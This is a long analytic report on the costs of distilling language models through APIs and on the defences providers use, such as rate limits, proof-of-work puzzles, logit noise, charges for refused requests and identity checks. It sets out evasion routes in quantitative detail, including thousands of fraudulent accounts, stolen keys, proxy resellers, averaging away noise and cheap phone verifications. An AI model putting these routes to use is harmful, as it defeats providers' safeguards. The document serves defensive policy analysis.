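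The distillation campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 involved about 16 million exchanges. Suppose the model costs \$5 per million input tokens and \$25 per million output tokens:

| Kind of query | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per query | Cost of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question with a worked answer | 500 | 1,000 | \$0.0275 | \$440,000 |
| One step of a programming task | 20,000 | 4,000 | \$0.20 | \$3.2 million |

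These totals are only illustrations. The prices are assumptions, and the real lengths are unpublished.

Long sessions are expensive because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each request. If each of 40 exchanges adds 1,000 tokens, the first request contains 1,000 tokens and the last contains 40,000. The software sends 820,000 input tokens in all, although only 40,000 are new. Providers often discount repeated text, which reduces the extra cost.

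Other uses are cheaper than the table suggests. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, DeepSeek in effect used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. At the prices above, having the model grade a 2,000-token answer with a ten-token verdict costs about one cent, while having it write the same answer to a 500-token question costs more than five cents. The saving shrinks if the grader reasons at length before giving its verdict.

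Even the larger total is much less than the cost of training a leading model from scratch. *Caliber* notes that training Llama 3 405B took 30.84 million hours of GPU time, which would cost about \$62 million at \$2 an hour. However, an attacker who buys 16 million answers still needs a base model and the computing power to train it on those answers.

### What a given budget buys

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, measured how well an attacker could copy a model for a few hundred dollars. BERT is a language model that Google released publicly, and many companies trained it further for a single task. The attackers started from the same public model and trained it on the target's answers, without access to the target's training data. Their prompts were either random words or text from Wikipedia. They used simple rules to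 turn a passage into a question.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Original | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | \$62 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | \$388 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (score out of 100) | 87,599 | \$115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
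| Answering yes or no about a passage | 9,427 | \$5 | 76.1% | – | 66.8% |
| The same yes-or-no task | 471,350 | \$516 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% |

The \$5 copy was poor value, since always giving the more common answer would have scored 62.1%. Copies also matched the original models less closely on unusual inputs. The copy trained on Wikipedia-style questions scored only 59.2 out of 100 for agreement with the original passage-reading model on questions of that kind.

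Krishna and colleagues then varied the number of Wikipedia queries, taking the size of the target's own training set as the standard budget:

| Task | A tenth of the budget | Standard budget | Ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Sentence pairs | 68.0% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Finding an answer | 72.4 | 86.1 | 89.4 |
| Yes or no | 62.1% | 66.8% | 70.3% |

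When the task is finding an answer, going from a tenth of the budget to the full budget costs roughly \$100 and adds 13.7 points, or about \$8 a point. Going to ten times the budget costs about \$1,000 more and adds 3.3 points, or over \$300 a point. An attacker who needs only a rough copy can stop early, and a control that doubles the price hurts most when the attacker wants the last few points.

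The dollar figures are now mainly of historical interest. Each target did one narrow task, and the researchers estimated most of the costs from Google's prices for similar language services. Copying a general-purpose model means covering many more tasks, and long generated answers cost more than labels.

There is less evidence on diminishing returns in language-model distillation. When Libon and colleagues let an attacker repeat the same school mathematics problems to an undefended teacher model, the attacker gained almost nothing from the extra queries. New prompts might remain useful for longer.

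An attacker's gain also depends on how it uses the answers. Alibaba reported that a Qwen3 student scored 55.0% on a mathematics competition after learning from a teacher's finished answers, compared with 74.4% after learning from the teacher's feedback on the student's own attempts. Alibaba owned the teacher, so it had access that an outsider would lack. Still, the 19-point gap suggests that the number of queries alone is a poor guide to what an attacker has gained.

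### How much distillation explains

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that appeared competitive with OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of about \$6 million. Just Security argues that engineering alone does not explain this apparent efficiency, which some people took as a sign that China had found a better way to develop AI. It cites the campaigns that American companies disclosed in February 2026, and notes that Microsoft researchers had earlier seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Anthropic says that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models.

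According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting an OpenAI model to reveal its hidden reasoning. The newsletter also gives fear of distillation as the probable reason Google soon stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users.

All this is good evidence that companies tried to distil American models and that American companies took the threat seriously, but much weaker evidence of how much distillation improved the Chinese models. Just Security acknowledges that the gain from any campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on the skill being copied and how well the company can use the data.

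Extra computing power could also explain the progress, since it would improve a model even without distillation. Just Security reports that a senior US official believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and that Chinese companies had used American computing power through data centres in other countries. The two explanations overlap, though, if distillation at scale also requires advanced chips, as Anthropic says.

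The published volumes can support either side. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the 16 million exchanges, leaving roughly three million for DeepSeek and Moonshot together. At 1,000 tokens per answer, that is three billion tokens, while leading models train on trillions in their first stage. But later stages need far less data, and a few billion well-chosen tokens could teach valuable skills in programming or tool use. The figures also exclude campaigns that Anthropic missed and campaigns against other providers.

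Anthropic has a stake in this question because it competes with these companies and uses distillation as an argument for restricting chip exports to China. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), it again says that distillation has helped overseas laboratories keep pace. It also reports a fall in extraction, which could eventually provide a test of that claim. Just Security says that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If extraction from Claude was a major cause of their progress, the gap should widen, unless the distillers have switched to other providers or already collected what they need.

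The evidence so far supports the claim that distillation gave these companies useful training data cheaply, but it isn't enough to determine what share of their progress came from distillation.

### When list price misleads

Attackers often pay less than the formula suggests, because someone else covers part of the bill:

| Source of access | What the attacker pays | Who bears the rest |
|---|---|---|
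| Flat-rate subscription | A fixed monthly fee | The provider |
| Free credits | The cost of opening accounts | The provider |
| Stolen key | The cost of obtaining the key | The key's owner |
| Discounted resale | The reseller's price | Depends on how the reseller got access |

A flat-rate subscription can greatly reduce the cost of queries. Suppose one costs \$200 a month and allows 1,000 queries a day. An attacker who uses the whole allowance makes 30,000 queries a month and pays about 0.7 cents for each. Sixteen million programming queries would then cost about \$107,000 instead of \$3.2 million. Most honest subscribers use only part of their allowance, so providers can afford to offer a flat rate.

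Free credits matter more when queries are cheap. Krishna and colleagues' estimate of \$62.35 for copying the film-review classifier matches the price of 67,349 queries at \$1 per thousand with the first 5,000 free. For a language model at 20 cents a query, a \$5 credit buys only 25 queries, so collecting credits is worthwhile only if accounts are very cheap to open.

According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic says that proxy services resell access to Claude and other models at scale, and mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A reseller may be able to charge less than the provider if it gets access through subscriptions, credits or stolen keys. But an attacker who buys from a reseller like the shadow APIs described earlier may get a different model from the one they paid for, and so distil the wrong one.

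These differences affect which controls work. Doubling the price per token doubles the cost for an attacker who pays list price but doesn't affect one with a flat-rate subscription. If the attacker uses a stolen key, the victim pays the higher bill.

### What else the attacker could buy

An attacker can also use an open-weight teacher, a model whose developer publishes its parameters for anyone to run. The attacker then pays only for computing power, sees every logit and faces no account limits. Some developers' licences also permit distillation. But if the best open models are several months behind the best closed ones, an attacker still has a reason to target the closed ones for the abilities that open models lack.

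Open models can also pass on capabilities that their developers distilled from other models. The Tribune reports Anthropic's claim that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models while developing GLM-5.3, which a US government centre judged the most cyber-capable open-weight model. If so, someone who distils GLM-5.3 can benefit from that extraction without querying an American provider.

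People can also write training data, but hiring them is expensive. Suppose an expert earns \$60 an hour and takes half an hour to write a worked solution. A million solutions would cost \$30 million, compared with \$27,500 for a million short answers from the API or \$200,000 for a million programming answers. The API's price would have to rise at least 150-fold before the expert became cheaper. But experts can provide knowledge that no model has, and their work doesn't contain a teacher model's mistakes.

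A provider can't deter distillation by raising its prices to match the cost of human experts, because honest customers would leave long before prices got that high. A moderate price rise is more likely to send the attacker to an open model, at least for skills that an open model already has.

### Rate limits and prepayment

Rate limits slow an attacker down. At 1,000 queries per account per day, 16 million queries would take one account about 44 years, or 534 accounts about 30 days. An honest customer with a sudden burst of work has to wait or ask for a higher limit. Rate limits fail against an attacker with many accounts, whose costs then depend mainly on the price of each new account.

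According to The Tribune, Anthropic caps the usage of persistent abusers, bans accounts and charges for some blocked queries. The company reports a single drop in extraction for all its measures combined, which doesn't show how much the caps contribute.

Prepayment, where customers buy credit before they use it, stops an attacker from running up a large bill and disappearing. It also limits a thief with a stolen key to the credit in the account. But it doesn't change the price of a query. A company prepared to spend \$440,000 on distillation can pay in advance, while a small developer may find it harder to tie up even a modest sum. Prepayment also fails when the attacker uses a stolen card, since the provider may have to refund the money after delivering the answers.

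### Puzzles that get harder

Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed requiring a customer's computer to solve a puzzle before the provider releases an answer. The computer tries different endings to a given string until a hash function turns the result into a number that begins with $k$ zeros in binary. This takes $2^k$ attempts on average, so ten zeros require about 1,000 attempts and each further zero doubles the work. The provider can check the solution with a single calculation.

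The puzzles get harder for customers whose queries reveal more about the model. To estimate this, the provider trains a panel of models on its data and asks them to vote on each query's label. The voting is noisy, and the chance that noise changes the result is at most about

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i \neq i^*} \operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*} - n_i}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $n_i$ is the number of votes for class $i$, $i^*$ is the leading class, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and erfc is a standard function that falls towards zero as its input grows. Suppose 100 models choose between two classes and $\sigma$ is 20. A vote of 90 to 10 gives a chance of 0.2%, while a vote of 55 to 45 gives 36%. Close votes count as more revealing. The provider adds up each customer's cost and sets the difficulty by comparing it with what honest customers normally accumulate. It needs to store only one number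 per customer.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the method on four data sets and eight attacks. Attackers' queries revealed information up to seven times as fast as honest customers' queries. The puzzles multiplied attackers' computing effort by as much as 100, while honest customers' effort less than doubled. The defence did not make answers less accurate for either group. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose queries that look less revealing, but those queries also tend to be less useful for training the copy.

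The honest customers in these tests sent random examples of the kind the model was built for. An attacker with a large supply of such examples could send the same queries and get the same easy puzzles. The method also depends on recognising each customer, so an attacker can keep the puzzles easy by spreading queries over several accounts.

Even a 100-fold increase may cost an attacker little. Suppose an honest customer's puzzle takes one second and an attacker's takes 100. Sixteen million of the attacker's puzzles would need about 444,000 hours on one processor core. At five cents an hour, that is about \$22,000, only 5% of the \$440,000 that the short answers would cost at list price. The puzzles would stop someone with a single computer, but they would be a small expense for a company that trains large models. It is also unclear how to apply the voting method to generated text, where two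 models can give equally good answers in different words.

### Noise with a known price

*Caliber*, published in August 2026, applies to endpoints that return scores. The provider adds random noise to the logits that it returns to suspicious accounts and leaves everyone else's unchanged. The strength of the noise is

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{S^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $S$ is the median gap between the model's two highest logits. Dividing by $S^2$ makes the same setting have a similar effect on different models. The provider chooses how much accuracy a suspicious account should lose and calculates the noise from a fitted curve. When the researchers fitted the curve separately to each of more than thirty combinations of model and data set, accuracy missed the target by only about 1% on average.

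An attacker can reduce the noise by sending the same input repeatedly and averaging the answers. Averaging $M$ answers reduces the noise strength from $v$ to $v/M$, and *Caliber* proves that no other way of combining them can guarantee a better result. If the provider sets $v$ at 1 and the attacker needs 0.05, each input takes 20 queries, which makes the attacker's bill 20 times as high at list price. The provider can also generate the noise from the input, so that repeats return identical answers. The attacker then has to find slightly different inputs for which the model gives nearly the same logits.

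The proof covers only the recovery of one input's exact scores, which an extraction attacker may not need. A student model trained on thousands of different inputs can average out some of the noise. In the paper's full extraction tests, the copies' accuracy generally followed the provider's chosen setting, but this experimental result doesn't guarantee the same for other attacks.

Mild noise has another weakness, because it changes the scores but usually leaves the top label intact. Krishna and colleagues' copies lost less than one percentage point when trained on labels alone instead of full probabilities. Against an attack like theirs, the provider would need enough noise to change many labels.

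Customers whom the provider wrongly suspects would also get wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answers 71.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but only about 57% at a setting that keeps 80% of its accuracy. *Caliber* argues that a provider can flag accounts more readily because a mistake only adds noise to the answers instead of closing the account. This is true for a customer who needs only rough scores, but customers sorting medical records might prefer a ban, which they would at least notice.

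### Charging for blocked requests

Since 24 September 2026, Clubic reports, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before the model produces any output. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories:

| Reason for blocking | Charged before any output? |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Yes |
| Possible help with competing AI models | Yes |
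| Possible biological harm | Yes |
| Possible cyber harm | No |
| Other harms | No |

Anthropic says it charges for refused requests in the categories where it has measured few false positives, to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If the model refuses before producing any output, the customer pays only for the input. If it stops partway through an answer, the customer also pays for the output so far. Anthropic had already told developers in *Streaming refusals* that they would pay for output up to the refusal.

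The charge matters most when the filter blocks nearly every attempt. Let $s$ be the chance that an attempt succeeds, $c$ the cost of a successful query and $b$ the charge for a blocked one. The average cost of a success is

$$c + \left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right) b$$

With the prices and lengths assumed earlier, and assuming that the filter blocks every failure before any output, the results are:

| Kind of query | Blocked requests free | Charged, 1 in 2 succeeds | Charged, 1 in 500 succeeds |
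|---|---|---|---|
| Short question | \$0.0275 | \$0.03 | \$1.28 |
| Programming step | \$0.20 | \$0.30 | \$50.10 |

OpenAI measured a success rate of one in 500 for attacks on its own latest model that targeted reasoning from an earlier request. At that rate, the charge would raise the cost of a million successful short queries from \$27,500 to about \$1.3 million. If one in two attacks succeeded, it would add less than 10%. Anthropic hasn't published the effect of the charge by itself, and the fall in extraction it reported came less than three weeks after the charge began.

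Wrongly blocked queries cost honest customers little on average. A company that sends a million programming queries a month at list price pays \$200,000. If Anthropic wrongly blocks 0.1% of them, all in a category where it charges for blocked queries, the company pays about \$100 for those blocks. But some customers will be blocked far more often than average. Software that asks the model to fill in a field called "reasoning" may trigger the filter repeatedly, and Anthropic recommends no other model for such requests, so the developer has to rewrite the prompt. Harmless machine-learning research can be blocked under the category for competing AI models. If another Claude model then answers, the researcher pays for both attempts. Blocked requests also use up part of the customer's rate limit.

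Anthropic also bears a cost. The Tribune reports that the company has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At the assumed prices, each trillion would have brought in \$5 million to \$25 million, depending on how much of it was output, before the cost of serving the traffic.

The charge has no effect on an attacker who collects ordinary visible answers, because the filter would not normally block those requests. It is also useless against someone with a stolen key, because the key's owner pays for every request, including the failed ones.

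## Verifying who the customer is

Many controls, such as rate limits and charges for blocked requests, work only if the provider can recognise its customers. Customer verification ties each account to something outside the provider's systems, such as a phone number, a payment card, a person or a company.

### Levels of verification

| Check | What it shows | What it leaves open | What it usually unlocks |
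|---|---|---|---|
| No login | Only a network address | Whether two visitors are the same person | Free chat with low limits |
| Email | Someone can read mail sent to the address | Who they are and how many addresses they have | A free account |
| Phone | Someone can receive a code at the number | Who controls the number, and for how long | A free account, sometimes with trial credit |
| Payment card | A card issuer has approved a payment | Whether the customer is the cardholder | Paid plans and API use |
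| Government identity document | A person has a valid document and, if there is a selfie, looks like its photograph | Whom they work for and who else uses the account | Some restricted models and features |
| Verified organisation | A registered company exists and someone can act for it | Who ultimately controls it | Some restricted products and models |
| Vetted programme | The provider has reviewed the customer's identity and purpose | Whether the customer keeps to that purpose | Fewer refusals and specialised models |

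Providers combine these checks in different ways, especially at the lower levels. The checks differ in how many identities they allow one person to have. Anyone can open several email accounts, and many people have more than one phone number or card, but few have more than one or two passports. Companies fall in between, because an owner can register another one.

### What providers require

OpenAI began verifying organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), a customer needed a government-issued document to unlock advanced models. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks that were in place by November 2026. In the identity check, a person photographs an original document and may also have to take a selfie. In the business check, a company supplies its legal name, address and official documents,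 which OpenAI may compare with registration or tax records. Each person can verify only one account or organisation.

OpenAI requires these checks only for certain products, features or models, and customers who fail keep the access they already had. Verification therefore doesn't stop someone from distilling a model that any paying customer can use.

OpenAI's vetted programme for cybersecurity, now called Daybreak, goes further. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that customers who passed stricter checks would get more powerful models, while Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations. OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers in August. At the end of November, OpenAI listed the following access:

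| Access | General models | Specialised cyber models | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Normal safeguards | None | No application needed |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | None | Individuals, companies and governments |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval | Businesses |

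Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. Customers can't resell their access, relay other people's requests through it or build it into a product for outsiders.

Individuals who want Daybreak Blue need a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key, a small device for signing in. OpenAI gave existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also send their requests from approved network addresses. The security key and the address restriction make a stolen verified account harder to use than if OpenAI checked only an identity document.

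Daybreak is meant to prevent cyberattacks, but most distillers are not seeking cyberattack capabilities. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 mainly sought abilities in programming, tool use and reasoning, which providers sell to ordinary customers.

Anthropic uses the company Persona to verify identities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a customer may have to show a document when they try to use certain capabilities, or during a routine check of the platform. An organisation also gives its registration number. Because some checks happen after signup, Anthropic can check an account after its pattern of use changes. Anthropic has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often.

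The large American providers have different policies on Chinese-owned customers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*, published in July 2026, reports that OpenAI serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Google allows use of its services in Singapore and Hong Kong under policies that forbid distillation. OpenAI and Google had reportedly supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

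In June, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. If that is right, Anthropic's stricter rule did not keep Alibaba out. A ban on Chinese-owned customers works only if the provider can find out who owns them, and a company that expects to be refused has a reason to hide its ownership. OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba the same month because it suspected distillation. It could do this more easily if they had signed up under their own names, but by then they might already have collected what they wanted.

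Customers can also buy access to models through cloud platforms. Amazon's Bedrock, for instance, offers versions of both Daybreak tiers. A customer on such a platform may have no account with the model's developer, in which case the developer depends on the platform's checks unless the two companies share records.

### The price of an identity

Verification can make extraction more expensive by raising the price of each account. The best public evidence comes from social media and shopping sites. Most of these send a code by text message to a new user's phone, and a large market sells the use of numbers that can receive such codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study in *Science*, tracked prices in this market for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages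 for the year to July 2025:

| Country | Average price of one phone verification |
|---|---|
| Russia | \$0.08 |
| United Kingdom | \$0.10 |
| United States | \$0.26 |
| Australia | \$3.24 |
| Japan | \$4.93 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo identification. Strict identification rules may therefore raise the price of a fake account more than 12-fold, but the comparison can't separate their effect from that of expensive SIM cards. An attacker can also buy verifications from a cheaper country if the platform accepts that country's phone numbers. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but continued to sell those from other countries.

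Prices also varied by platform, averaging \$0.08 per verification for Shopify, \$0.12 for Amazon and \$1.02 for WhatsApp. In The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025), one of the researchers suggests that WhatsApp may vet users more strictly, and the company says it also looks at technical and behavioural signals. But price reflects demand as well as difficulty. WhatsApp verifications became 15% more expensive on average before national elections, when more people apparently wanted them.

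List prices understate the cost of a working account if the buyer also pays for failed verifications. In the researchers' tests, one large vendor's verifications for US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time, while another's worked over 90%. At \$0.26 per attempt, a working account would cost about \$1.24 from the first vendor and \$0.29 from the second.

The university's summary gives no price for accounts with AI companies, so applying its figures to them is a rough guess. Anthropic counted about 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the 16 million exchanges in the February campaigns. At the average US price, phone verification for those accounts would have cost \$6,240, or about 1.4% of the \$440,000 estimated earlier for 16 million short answers.

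A better identity check could add much more to an attacker's cost per query. If an attacker pays $a$ for an identity and makes $q$ queries before the provider closes the account, the identity adds $a/q$ to the cost of each query. In the February campaigns, $q$ averaged about 667. The table compares this with a provider that closes accounts after 100 queries, using invented identity prices of \$5 and \$50.

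| Cost of an identity | Added per query, 667 queries per account | Added per query, 100 queries per account |
|---|---|---|
| \$0.26 | 0.04 cents | 0.26 cents |
| \$5 | 0.75 cents | 5 cents |
| \$50 | 7.5 cents | 50 cents |

A short answer costs 2.75 cents under the same assumptions. An identity that lasted for 667 queries would have to cost about \$18 to double that, but one that lasted for 100 would have to cost only \$2.75. Verification that makes new identities expensive is therefore worth more to a provider that also detects distillers quickly, and vice versa. For a programming query at 20 cents, the two figures would be about \$133 and \$20, so the same check adds proportionally less to the costs of an attacker who wants expensive answers.

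### Bans that last and names to pursue

When Anthropic banned an account in one of the proxy networks it studied, another account took its place. A ban is harder to get around if the provider has tied the account to a person's passport rather than just an email address. OpenAI also lets each person verify only one account or organisation, so a banned customer can't verify a second company with the same document.

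To enforce a lasting ban, the provider, or the company that checks documents for it, has to keep a record of everyone banned and check each new applicant against that record. If it deletes all identity data after a month, a banned customer can then return with the same passport. The ban also won't extend to other companies' APIs unless the provider shares information with them.

Companies can get around bans. The Atlantic Council found that spyware sellers often set up subsidiaries in other countries to avoid restrictions, and that their founders and staff reappeared at new firms. It recommends tracking the people who own and run restricted companies as well as the companies' names. This would help a provider recognise a new company owned by someone from a restricted one, but would also put some people under suspicion because of a former employer.

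Verified names can also help a provider find out who was responsible for an attack, though they aren't always necessary. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through network addresses and other data attached to requests. Some of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, and data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. But outsiders can't easily check inferences from this kind of data, and a signed application from a named company would be simpler to explain to a court.

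False documents could also help a provider's legal case against a customer. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, argues that the United States should punish industrial-scale fraud instead of distillation, a technique that every AI laboratory uses. Most people recognise lying to pass an identity check as fraud, while a customer who trained a model on honestly purchased answers may have broken only the terms of service. Even a strong case may achieve little if the customer and its assets are in a country that won't enforce the judgment.

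### Real customers and borrowed names

An identity check can confirm that a customer is real, but not what they will do. A genuine company may resell its access, and a genuine person may lend their name to someone else. In both cases the documents are valid, so inspecting them more carefully wouldn't help. A person who lends their name could lose access or face legal action if the provider traces the traffic. This risk may deter an employee with a career to protect more than a stranger who needs the money.

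Some attackers don't need an account. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign buyers have purchased logs of other people's conversations from legitimate accounts. The provider sees only an ordinary customer asking ordinary questions. However, the buyer gets only the questions that customers happened to ask and can't follow up on a promising answer.

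A signup check also can't detect later changes in how an account is used. A company might pass in January as a small translation business, but its account could start sending distillation prompts in June after a change of owner or the theft of its key. The joint advisory from the three US security agencies therefore recommends both stronger identity verification and closer monitoring, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The advisory's warning signs include accounts that run nonstop and sudden changes in identifying data. Legitimate automated services may also run all night, so the first sign is weak by itself. Either sign could justify a second identity check, which would reveal some stolen or transferred accounts but not a customer who had agreed to help the attacker.

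Verification can still make monitoring more useful. A translation business that sends 50,000 advanced programming problems looks stranger than an unknown account that does the same. But the provider can notice the mismatch only if it asked what the business does and kept the answer.

### Privacy, exclusion and independent research

A leaked passport scan or face photograph can do lasting harm, because people can't change their faces the way they change a password. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users worried about what would happen to their data. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, not to train models. Persona keeps the images, and Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal.

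This addresses the concern about training better than the concern about leaks. In *Organization Verification Policy*, on OpenAI's forum, a customer also names Persona as the company that runs OpenAI's checks. If so, one company holds documents from customers of both providers, and a single breach could affect both groups.

Other customers can't pass, even if they are honest. In the same forum post, the user asks whether a Russian passport disqualifies its holder everywhere or only in certain countries, and complains that Persona explains little about which countries it supports. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts digital identity cards. OpenAI also limits each person to one verification, so a consultant who runs two small companies would need someone else to verify the second.

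Mistakes can be hard to correct. Another forum user, ryanlldridge, submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the physical document. OpenAI rejected it and then told the user that verification was no longer available to the organisation. OpenAI now says that staff can't override a result and that only some customers can retry or appeal. Anthropic allows several attempts, and customers who still fail can ask for help.

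Providers can reply that a customer who fails a check usually loses access only to the restricted models. That is a fair answer while there are few such models, but it gets weaker as providers put more of their best models behind verification, since a developer who can't pass would then have to compete using older ones.

Identity verification creates different problems for independent researchers. Someone testing whether a provider has secretly changed a model gets better evidence by staying anonymous, because the provider can't then give them special treatment. A researcher who studies extraction may send the same queries as a distiller, and a ban tied to their passport would be harder to recover from than the loss of one account. Individuals also can't apply for Daybreak's Red tier, so a skilled researcher without a company normally can't test the specialised cyber models.

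According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI acknowledged in September that limiting Astra would prevent some legitimate defensive work. It also said that the same abilities would make attackers more effective. That risk is a good reason to restrict help with cyberattacks, but it doesn't show that researchers who measure ordinary answers should have to give their names.

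A verification company could reduce several of these problems by confirming only that an applicant is a real person who hasn't applied before, and giving the provider a random number instead of a name. If the provider banned that number, the person couldn't get another. However, the verification company would still hold the person's identity documents, and the provider would have less evidence for attribution or a legal case unless the company could reveal the name under a court order.

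### From NSTM-4 to the November chip rule

Companies chose most of these checks themselves. The US government's main statement on distillation, a White House memorandum known as NSTM-4, did not require them. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) dates it to 23 April 2026 and says it was addressed to the heads of executive departments and agencies.

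The memorandum accuses foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) sets out what the administration promised to do:

- share information about attackers and their tactics with American AI companies
- help those companies coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with industry
- explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable

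None of these commitments requires a provider to find out who its customers are. The IAPS policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) argues that NSTM-4 needs more specific accountability mechanisms.

The day before the memorandum appeared, a committee of the US House of Representatives advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify the companies behind extraction attacks and the operators who supply them with fraudulent accounts. It would also create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions. The bill still had to pass both houses of Congress.

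If the government used the bill to restrict dealings with a Chinese laboratory, cloud platforms and API resellers would have to screen their customers for links to it. Just Security calls the industry's concern about this burden legitimate. It also reports that AI companies have shared little information about distillation because they fear breaking competition law, which limits how much one provider's verified list of offenders can help another.

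In June the government briefly imposed a much stricter requirement on Anthropic. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes an unpublished Commerce Department letter, dated 12 June, that required the company to obtain export licences before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. An email address, phone number or card doesn't prove nationality, so Anthropic could not have used ordinary account checks to separate foreign users from Americans. It suspended access, and on 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners. Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

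The security agencies' advisory followed on 8 September. It recommends stronger identity verification, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

In mid-November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule that imposes duties to identify customers, but it mainly concerns computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. If the data centre won't supply enough information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knew of a violation. This gives both the supplier and the data centre a strong reason to keep good records.

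The rule also covers affiliates whose ultimate parent is in a restricted country, as well as data-centre customers that train or provide models for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An AI company that rents computing power to serve a Chinese customer could therefore be covered. But the threshold is based on computing capacity rather than queries, and a distiller that buys a few million answers through thousands of accounts may use too little capacity to reach it.

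The rule had not taken effect when WilmerHale wrote on 18 November, because the department had not yet published it in the Federal Register. WilmerHale also questions whether the department has the authority to impose all of it, since the department had earlier supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers over remote access, which Congress has not passed.

The Atlantic Council wants similar duties for the sale of model access, with every reseller and business customer disclosing its ultimate owners. This would cover companies that a developer never deals with directly and so can't check at signup. But small resellers would have to pay to investigate their customers, and a dishonest reseller could still submit false information.

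## Many accounts under one operator

Rate limits, bans and charges for blocked requests all apply to accounts, and one operator can hold thousands of them. Posing as many independent users in this way is called a Sybil attack, a term John Douceur introduced in *The Sybil Attack* (2002).

Douceur studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers deal directly with each other. Such a network might protect a file by storing copies on what appear to be five computers, but if one operator is behind all five identities, a single failure can destroy every copy. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a network can rule out one operator posing as several only under unrealistic conditions. An API provider is better placed because it decides who gets an account, but it can vouch only for what its checks establish, and an account opened with a stolen card may pass them.

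### What replacing accounts costs

Suppose an account makes $q$ queries before the provider stops it, and a replacement costs $c$. An attacker who wants $N$ queries at a price of $p$ each needs about $N/q$ accounts and pays

$$Np + \frac{cN}{q}$$

The accounts cost more than the queries when $c/q$ is greater than $p$, however many queries the attacker wants. The table gives the cost of the accounts needed for one million short answers. At the prices assumed earlier, the answers themselves cost \$27,500.

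| Queries per account | Accounts needed | At \$0.30 per account | At \$3 per account | At \$30 per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | \$300 | \$3,000 | \$30,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | \$3,000 | \$30,000 | \$300,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | \$30,000 | \$300,000 | \$3,000,000 |

The accounts cost more than the answers in six of the nine cases, but in only three for a million programming queries, which cost \$200,000. Stopping accounts ten times sooner adds as much to the attacker's bill as making each account ten times more expensive.

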